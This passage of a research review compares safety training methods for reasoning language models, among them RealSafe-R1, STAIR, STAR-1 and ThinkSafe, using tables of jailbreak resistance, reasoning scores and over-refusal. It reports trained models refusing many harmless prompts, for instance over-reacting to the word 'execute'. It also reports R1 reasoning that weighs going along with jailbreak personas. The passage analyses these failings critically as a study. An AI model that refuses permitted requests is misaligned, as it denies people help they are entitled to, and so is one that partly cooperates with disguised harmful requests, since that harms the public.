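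The 8B RealSafe-R1 also did better than the version that Zhang and colleagues trained in their reproduction of deliberative alignment. RealSafe-R1 scored 0.75 for goodness under PAIR and 0.99 under PAP, compared with 0.58 and 0.59 for the earlier model. Dropping the policies may have helped, but the full R1 also wrote the training examples for RealSafe-R1, whereas the 8B model had written its own in the earlier experiment, and the newer dataset contained more jailbreaks.

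It is unclear how much reasoning contributes to RealSafe-R1's safety gains. Jiang and colleagues inserted an empty chain of thought to make the original 8B distilled model skip its reasoning. With no further training, its share of safe answers rose from 46.6% to 99.7% on StrongREJECT's plain requests and from 48.8% to 96.8% on a set of 250 jailbreaks. So the distilled model could already refuse when it didn't reason first. Zhang and colleagues did not test RealSafe-R1 with its reasoning switched off, or train a version on the same prompts with short refusals. Some of the gain could come from a greater readiness to refuse rather than better analysis of requests.

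### The comparison with SafeChain

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the 8B model trained on SafeChain, the dataset from Jiang's group. A lower StrongREJECT score indicates a safer model.

| 8B model | Original | SafeChain | RealSafe-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| StrongREJECT, PAIR | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| StrongREJECT, PAP | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
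| WildChat fully refused (%) | 53.2 | 56.6 | 79.0 |
| XSTest unsafe prompts fully refused (%) | 24.5 | 25.0 | 87.0 |
| XSTest safe prompts fully answered (%) | 90.8 | 97.6 | 56.8 |

RealSafe-R1 performs far better on every row about harmful requests and far worse on the last row. SafeChain made the model slightly more willing to answer safe prompts, reducing full refusals from 6.8% to 0.4%.

The two datasets explain much of this. Jiang and colleagues drew 50,000 instructions evenly from four categories, two harmful and two harmless. They had the 70B distilled model answer each one five times, and kept an instruction only if Llama Guard, a safety classifier, classified all five answers as safe. Of the 40,000 instructions in the final dataset, 22,112 are harmless. Answers to the harmful ones had to be classified as safe but didn't have to be refusals. The 70B model had already answered these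 instructions safely all five times, so they probably teach a model little about difficult cases.

Zhang and colleagues describe RealSafe-R1 as the better trade-off of the two, but that depends on the use. RealSafe-R1 may be preferable for a public chatbot that receives many jailbreak attempts. A nurse or a crime novelist, however, would be frustrated by a model that gives incomplete answers or none to more than two in five harmless questions of this type.

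### Did the models keep their reasoning ability?

The paper's title claims safety "without compromising reasoning capability". The main evidence is the average score on five tests, which rose at every model size except 1.5B. One of the five, TruthfulQA, measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, which is useful to know but isn't the kind of reasoning that matters for the safety tax. The table therefore lists TruthfulQA separately. It shows the change from each original model in percentage points.

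| Model | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Average of these four | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | +0.1 | −5.7 | −0.3 | −1.8 | −1.9 | +3.1 |
| 7B | +1.2 | −3.1 | +1.4 | −3.6 | −1.0 | +7.3 |
| 8B | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −3.0 | −0.8 | +6.4 |
| 14B | +1.0 | +4.8 | +0.7 | −1.8 | +1.2 | +7.2 |
| 32B | −0.2 | −3.5 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −1.1 | +7.6 |

Without TruthfulQA, the average fell at four sizes and rose at one. (The paper also understates the 1.5B model's loss on the five-test average. It prints a fall of 0.1 points, but the individual scores give 0.9.)

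I wouldn't read much into the size of these changes, because AIME accounts for most of them. It has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Averaging several attempts reduces sampling noise, but 30 questions are still weak evidence for a change of a few points. Excluding AIME as well removes the 14B model's gain and leaves average changes ranging from almost zero to a loss of 1.1 points.

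The scores are unstable. On the model card for *RealSafe-R1-7B*, which reports five runs, AIME accuracy rises from 55.7% to 57.1% after the safety training, but in the paper it falls from 62.2% to 59.1%. The original 7B model scores 93.7% on MATH-500 in the paper and 88.2% on the card, a difference larger than almost any effect of the retraining. SafeChain's results are also unstable. In the RealSafe-R1 paper, SafeChain scores 10 points below the original 8B model on AIME, which accounts for its whole deficit on the four tests, but in Jiang's evaluation the same training raised AIME accuracy from 16.7% to 43.3%.

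LiveCodeBench shows the only consistent sign of damage, with scores falling at all five model sizes. The model card shows a similar drop for the 7B model, from 38.2% to 34.7%. The test has 166 problems, so the losses in the paper amount to between one and six problems. Each loss is small, but a drop at every size is harder to attribute to chance.

The safety tax seems small, perhaps a point on average and somewhat more in programming. That is far less than the 31 points that Huang and colleagues measured with short refusals. The difference is probably due partly to the style of the data and partly to the lighter training, with one pass over the data instead of five.

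### Over-refusal

The larger drawback is that the retrained models refuse more harmless requests. Unlike the STAIR paper, the RealSafe-R1 paper reports both halves of XSTest. It understates the problem as "a slight increase in refusals on safe inputs", citing the 8B model, whose full compliance with safe prompts fell from 90.8% to 56.8%. The 7B model did much worse, falling from 90.0% to 9.6%. The 1.5B model fell from 78.4% to 18.4%, the 14B from 94.0% to 74.8%, and the 32B from 94.0% to 79.2%.

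After learning to recognise harm, a model should refuse many more unsafe prompts but few more safe ones. A rough measure of this is the full refusal rate on unsafe prompts minus the rate on safe prompts. The gap would be 100 points for a perfect model and about zero for one that refused at random.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused (%) | Safe prompts refused (%) | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
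|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.5 → 85.5 | 18.0 → 72.0 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| 7B | 35.5 → 98.0 | 8.4 → 88.8 | 27.1 | 9.2 |
| 8B | 24.5 → 87.0 | 6.8 → 35.6 | 17.7 | 51.4 |
| 14B | 24.5 → 87.0 | 4.8 → 23.6 | 19.7 | 63.4 |
| 32B | 26.5 → 81.0 | 4.8 → 18.8 | 21.7 | 62.2 |

The three larger models became much better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. The 7B model became worse at it, and the small change at 1.5B could be chance. Counting partial refusals as refusals gives the same pattern. The excellent safety scores of the two smallest models therefore mostly reflect a tendency to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. The 7B model card lists a 99.8% refusal rate on StrongREJECT's plain requests but no results for harmless ones, so a developer relying on it would not learn of the problem.

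For comparison, Röttger and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the same safe prompts. They called this substantial exaggerated safety, and Meta removed the system prompt after this and other criticism. RealSafe-R1's 8B model refuses at close to Llama 2's rate, and its 7B model refuses more than twice as often.

Even the 32B model can refuse a harmless question because of a single word. It refused to say how best to "execute a risky plan", a question that the original model answered with a structured list of steps. Röttger and colleagues attribute such mistakes to oversensitivity to particular words, and this looks like a clear case. A chain of thought ought to help here, since a little analysis shows that "execute" means "carry out" in this question.

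Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the lack of harmless prompts in the training data. This is convincing but incomplete. When every example ends in a refusal, a model can do well in training by learning to refuse everything, and SafeChain, whose prompts are mostly harmless, had the opposite effect on the same 8B model. But all five RealSafe-R1 models were trained on essentially the same data, so the lack of harmless prompts can't explain why the 7B model did so much worse than the 8B. Size is unlikely to account for a difference that large, and the starting models may matter more. DeepSeek built the 1.5B and 7B versions on Qwen models specialised for mathematics, and the other three on general-purpose models. A mathematics model may have been trained less on the everyday meanings that separate a safe prompt from an unsafe one.

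Adding harmless prompts may not be enough to prevent over-refusal. Half of STAIR's prompts were ordinary instructions, and it still increased over-refusal in the test by Mou's group. Ordinary instructions rarely sound dangerous, so they give a model little practice at recognizing harmless requests that do. SafeChain includes 11,056 harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks, and neither Tsinghua dataset has a comparable set.

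## Outside tests, later Tsinghua work and reception

Other researchers have mostly used STAIR and RealSafe-R1 as baselines for their own methods. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (February 2026) includes STAIR among its baselines. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (November 2026) cites STAIR's published goodness scores, with a warning that they are not comparable with its own rate of unsafe answers. New tests of either method are less common. The most informative ones come from groups promoting their own methods, so their figures for STAIR and RealSafe-R1 are more useful than their rankings.

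### STAIR under three judges

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance's Seed research team and Hong Kong Baptist University, reports the broadest test of STAIR. The researchers ran the StrongREJECT requests both undisguised and under seven kinds of jailbreak. Three automated judges scored the answers from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B before and after STAIR training.

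| Judge | PAIR, before | PAIR, after | All eight conditions, before | All eight, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT's small judge model | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

STAIR helps according to all three judges, but their scores for its safety against PAIR differ widely. This may be because many answers contain some objectionable material but would be of little use to an attacker. Llama Guard would flag such an answer, while the StrongREJECT judge would give it only a modest harmfulness score.

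The middle row is the closest match to the original evaluation. STAIR's Llama model averages 0.82 over PAIR and PAP there, compared with the 0.88 that Yichi Zhang and colleagues reported. The untrained model's scores differ more, at 0.56 here and 0.41 in the STAIR paper, so the gain from STAIR is 0.26 here and 0.47 in the paper. Different judges and differently generated jailbreaks could explain this. STAIR did worst against PAIR and TAP, which both rewrite prompts repeatedly, and scored almost perfectly against fixed fictional scenarios.

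Cao's group also measured how often STAIR's Llama model refused safe prompts, which the STAIR paper had not reported. The model refused 36.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 6.4% for the original. Mou's group had found almost the same rate for the original model and 23.9% after training. Both increases are large, but the exact size of the problem is uncertain. In the Cao group's tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the average score was 61.4%, compared with 61.9% before training, which supports the claim that STAIR does little damage to general ability.

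The same paper offers evidence that this much over-refusal is avoidable. Cao and colleagues train a model to summarise the answer it would give, check that summary against safety policies, and only then answer or refuse. They reason that a disguise can hide the purpose of a request, but a draft answer tends to reveal it. STAIR, by contrast, analyses the request without drafting an answer first. With supervised fine-tuning alone, Cao and colleagues' Llama model scored 0.92 for goodness across the eight conditions and answered 97.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. The training data may have contributed as much to these results as the method, since more than half of the 80,426 examples are harmless, and 29,072 of the harmless ones imitate the form of a jailbreak.

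### The released RealSafe-R1 models

Cao's group ran a smaller test on RealSafe-R1. Llama Guard rated 73% of its answers safe on PAIR prompts developed against GPT-4o mini, and 98% on PAP prompts. The corresponding figures for STAIR's Llama model were 68% and 94%. But RealSafe-R1 answered only 51.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 59.7% of those in OKTest, another over-refusal test. The two methods thus look similar in safety, but RealSafe-R1 appears more prone to refuse safe prompts.

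*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) tested the released 7B and 32B models in more detail. The paper came from Minlie Huang's Conversational AI group, also at Tsinghua, working with Huawei's Noah's Ark laboratory. (The first author, Zhexin Zhang, is not the Yichi Zhang of STAIR and RealSafe-R1.) The researchers asked each of 50 harmful questions plainly, under PAP and under PAIR, and counted an attack as successful if Llama Guard classified the answer as unsafe. The reasoning column averages MATH-500, AIME and LiveCodeBench.

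| Model | Successful attacks (%) | Safe XSTest prompts refused (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 7B | 63.3 | 0.8 | 58.4 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | 3.3 | 36.0 | 58.3 |
| STAR-1, 7B | 18.7 | 34.0 | 58.9 |
| Huang group's model, 7B | 6.7 | 6.7 | 58.9 |
| Distilled R1, 32B | 52.0 | 2.0 | 73.5 |
| RealSafe-R1-32B | 5.3 | 16.0 | 72.3 |
| STAR-1, 32B | 19.3 | 12.4 | 70.6 |
| Huang group's model, 32B | 3.3 | 7.3 | 73.4 |

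These results support the main claims for RealSafe-R1. Safety improved greatly and reasoning barely changed. The 7B model gained 3.1 points on LiveCodeBench, where Yichi Zhang and colleagues had measured a loss of 3.6, so it is less certain that programming ability suffered.

The over-refusal figures for the 32B model are close, at 16.0% here and 18.8% in the RealSafe-R1 paper. For the 7B model they differ widely, at 36.0% here and 88.8% in that paper. Testing on only part of XSTest can't explain the gap. At 88.8%, the model fully refused all but 28 of the 250 safe prompts, so it should have refused at least 122 of any 150. The cause must be a difference in the weights, the way the model generated its answers, or the way the evaluators classified them. The 7B model refuses too much by either measurement, but its near-total refusal of safe prompts may be partly a product of one evaluation.

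In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at the Harbin Institute of Technology tested RealSafe-R1's recipe instead of the released models. They used its prompt to generate training data for two 14B reasoning models, then tested both on six collections of jailbreaks. The share of safe answers from the distilled R1 model rose from 21.9% to 84.2%, and Qwen3-14B improved by a similar amount. So the recipe also works against jailbreaks other than PAIR and PAP. It was much less effective against one collection that encrypts requests and embeds them in code, where only 35.2% of the distilled model's answers were safe. Wu and colleagues also found a high over-refusal rate.

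In their control condition, putting a set of safety rules in the untrained model's prompt gave 84.4% safe answers, as good as training on RealSafe-style data. The untrained model apparently already had much of the ability to refuse. Training still matters for open models, because anyone who downloads one can leave the rules out of the prompt.

### Why R1's safe answers can teach unsafe behaviour

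Zhang, Loye and colleagues tested RealSafe-R1 and also investigated why its approach works. They first trained the distilled 7B model on safe responses that R1 had generated without any special instruction. Both the reasoning and the answers had passed a filter, but PAIR's success rate fell only from 66% to 54%.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to look for faults in R1's reasoning. In some examples R1 failed to recognise the harm, weighed whether to comply, or added dangerous details while explaining its refusal. In others its answer contradicted its reasoning. The most important fault, which they call weak vacillation, was that R1 decided against the harmful request but still considered playing along with the persona or fictional setting around it. Their filter raised the share of examples with this fault from 33% to 66%, because each one looked harmless by itself.

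In another test with 250 examples per condition, removing every faulty pattern except weak vacillation did not help. Removing weak vacillation as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. A model trained on examples with weak vacillation seems to learn that partial cooperation is acceptable, and sometimes cooperates with the wrong part of a request.

RealSafe-R1's instruction to look for risks addresses the failure to notice harm but not the hesitation. The Huang group therefore wrote a stricter version, which requires R1 to refuse immediately once it finds a violation, ignore fictional framing, and open the answer with "Sorry". PAIR's average success rate across four models was 63% after training on R1's default responses, 26% after training on responses generated with the RealSafe-R1 instruction, and 13% with the stricter one. Each training set had the same number of safety examples.

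This finding is in tension with the original case for reasoning about safety. STAIR criticized models for refusing by reflex, yet here the better training examples reach a refusal quickly and cover fewer interpretations. This is probably because reasoning helps a model identify harm, but further reasoning after that mostly gives it more chances to justify complying.

### How much reasoning a refusal needs

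The same study shortened the reasoning further. GPT-4o wrote one set of chains of thought about a third as long as those from the RealSafe-R1 instruction, and a second set that checked each request against eight fixed categories of harm. On most of the models, training on either set worked about as well as training on the stricter R1 data. On the 32B model, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time after training on the first set and 2.7% after training on the second.

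Training on an empty chain of thought followed by a stock refusal left the 7B model as vulnerable as before. It made the 32B model safer, but cut its MATH-500 accuracy from 92.2% to 52.2%. These models refused without reasoning when they detected harm, but when they failed to detect it, they reasoned as usual and could still comply.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with STAR-1 and extended it to ordinary chat models. They trained each model on the same 1,000 examples with and without R1's reasoning. The table gives the average percentage of safe answers on four tests.

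| Model | Before | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 54.1 |
| Distilled R1, 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 79.2 |
| Distilled R1, 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 89.5 |
| Qwen chat model, 1.5B | 81.6 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| Qwen chat model, 7B | 80.7 | 93.8 | 97.5 |
| Llama chat model, 8B | 85.0 | 91.4 | 97.7 |

Including reasoning in the training examples clearly helps the distilled models, which supports RealSafe-R1's choice. It has the opposite effect on chat models, which is a problem for STAIR because it starts from chat models of the same kind. On the test of disguised requests, the Llama model gave safe answers 99.6% of the time after training on plain refusals and 87.2% after training on reasoning.

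This comparison only partly counts against STAIR. STAIR teaches its format with nearly 20,000 examples before any further training, whereas 1,000 examples of R1's long reasoning may have confused models that had never written that way. The comparison also measures only how often answers were safe, so it would not show whether training on plain refusals made the chat models refuse far more harmless requests, as it may have. Still, the conventional baselines in the STAIR paper were much weaker than the plain-refusal training here, and better examples of plain refusal might have narrowed the gap between them and STAIR.

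### Adding harmless examples

The RealSafe-R1 paper attributed over-refusal to the lack of harmless training prompts, and both rival groups tested that idea. Zhang, Loye and colleagues added 100 harmless prompts to their 1,000 safety examples. This lowered the 7B model's highest refusal rate on safe prompts, across the kinds of reasoning in the data, from 54.7% to 12.0%. Attack success rose from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%, a fairly small loss of safety.

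The result makes the model look better than it is, because the 100 prompts came from XSTest itself. The researchers tested on different prompts, but XSTest contains many variations on a few types of question, so the model had already seen questions similar to those in the test. This also affects the comparison with RealSafe-R1 in the table above.

STAR-1 provides a more demanding test, using harmless examples made without reference to XSTest. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn their harmful requests into similar but harmless ones and kept the 915 that R1 answered suitably. Across two models, adding these to the training data raised the average share of XSTest's safe prompts answered from 68.9% to 78.1%, but lowered the average safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%. Such examples help, then, but leave a good deal of over-refusal in place.

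### Fewer examples or smaller changes to the model

STAR-1 also challenges RealSafe-R1's use of 15,000 examples, since 1,000 carefully filtered ones were enough to make the models reliably refuse plain harmful requests. The larger dataset does seem to have an advantage against disguised requests. In the Huang group's tests, PAIR attacks succeeded 42% of the time against STAR-1's 7B model and 8% against RealSafe-R1's. In Wu's tests, STAR-1 training produced safe answers to 56.6% of jailbreaks, 28 percentage points below the RealSafe-R1 recipe.

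The number of examples is probably not the reason, and training on jailbreak prompts seems to matter more. The Huang group's own 1,000 safety examples all came from harmful questions wrapped in jailbreak templates, and PAIR succeeded only 12% of the time against the resulting 7B model.

Written policies do not explain over-refusal either. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a STAR-1 model refusing a harmless request because it contained the word "weed", and suggests that reasoning over external policies makes models too cautious. But RealSafe-R1 makes the same kind of mistake without using policies. Cao's group built its own version of deliberative alignment, which does use policies, and that model answered 97.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. It was also somewhat safer than RealSafe-R1, so the weak reproduction in the STAIR paper is not strong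 evidence against OpenAI's approach.

A different way to protect reasoning is to limit how much safety training can change the model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the short refusals from the original safety tax study but replaced full fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, LoRA keeps it fixed and learns a correction:

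$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. With $r = 1$, adjusting a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix means learning 8,000 values instead of 16 million. The idea is that refusing depends on a few directions in the model's weights, while full fine-tuning also disturbs many others that reasoning needs.

Corrections with $r = 1$ worked best. At their best checkpoints, the 7B models beat the original on every reasoning test, while their safety score was about 0.03 worse than with full fine-tuning. The 14B models lost a little accuracy and were about as safe. This weakens the RealSafe-R1 paper's explanation of the safety tax, because training data in R1's own style may be one way to preserve reasoning but isn't the only one.

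However, the study covers only undisguised requests and doesn't measure over-refusal, which training on short refusals can increase. Another group trained the distilled 7B and 8B models on similar data, also with low-rank updates but to different layers and with $r = 32$. Those models refused 43.6% and 50.0% of XSTest's safe prompts.

### Learning from the model's own refusals

That other group worked at the Korean university KAIST, the games company KRAFTON and UC Berkeley. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that even a good outside teacher pulls a model away from its own way of reasoning. They instead tell the model that a harmful prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then record its reasoning. The model answers harmless prompts without that instruction. Llama Guard removes unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest without the added instruction.

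The theory behind this uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Let $p$ be the model's distribution of answers to a prompt before safety training, $a$ the share of those answers that the safety filter accepts, and $p^+$ the distribution of the accepted ones. For any training data $q$ that contains only accepted answers,

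$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\log a + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^+).$$

The first term is the divergence that inevitably results from removing unsafe answers. If the filter accepts half of the model's answers, it is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The second is the additional divergence that arises when the training data differs from the model's own safe answers, as an outside teacher's data usually does. ThinkSafe avoids this second term on harmless prompts but not entirely on harmful ones, because the instruction to refuse changes how the model writes. Its advantage therefore depends on that change being small enough, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence does not by itself guarantee better performance.

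On the distilled 8B model, ThinkSafe kept average reasoning accuracy at 67.6%, almost the same as the original model's 67.7%, while STAR-1 lowered it to 64.5%. But STAR-1 gave harmful answers less often, averaging 14.1% over three tests, compared with 24.9% for ThinkSafe and 52.0% for the original. ThinkSafe refused only 1.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, while STAR-1 refused 12.0%.

The comparison may be unfair to STAR-1. Lee and colleagues' version of the 7B model gave harmful answers to 47.9% of StrongREJECT's plain requests, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 1.0% with the same judge. Huang and colleagues found no successful plain attacks on the released model. Lee and colleagues used low-rank updates throughout, which may have been too weak for a dataset of only 1,000 examples.

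ThinkSafe did not test RealSafe-R1, which is a difficult case for its argument. R1 is an outside teacher, but the distilled models already share its style. The severe damage in ThinkSafe's experiments came from mixing model families. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on safety data from a distilled R1 model of similar size. RealSafe-R1's much smaller losses are what the theory would predict for a familiar teacher.
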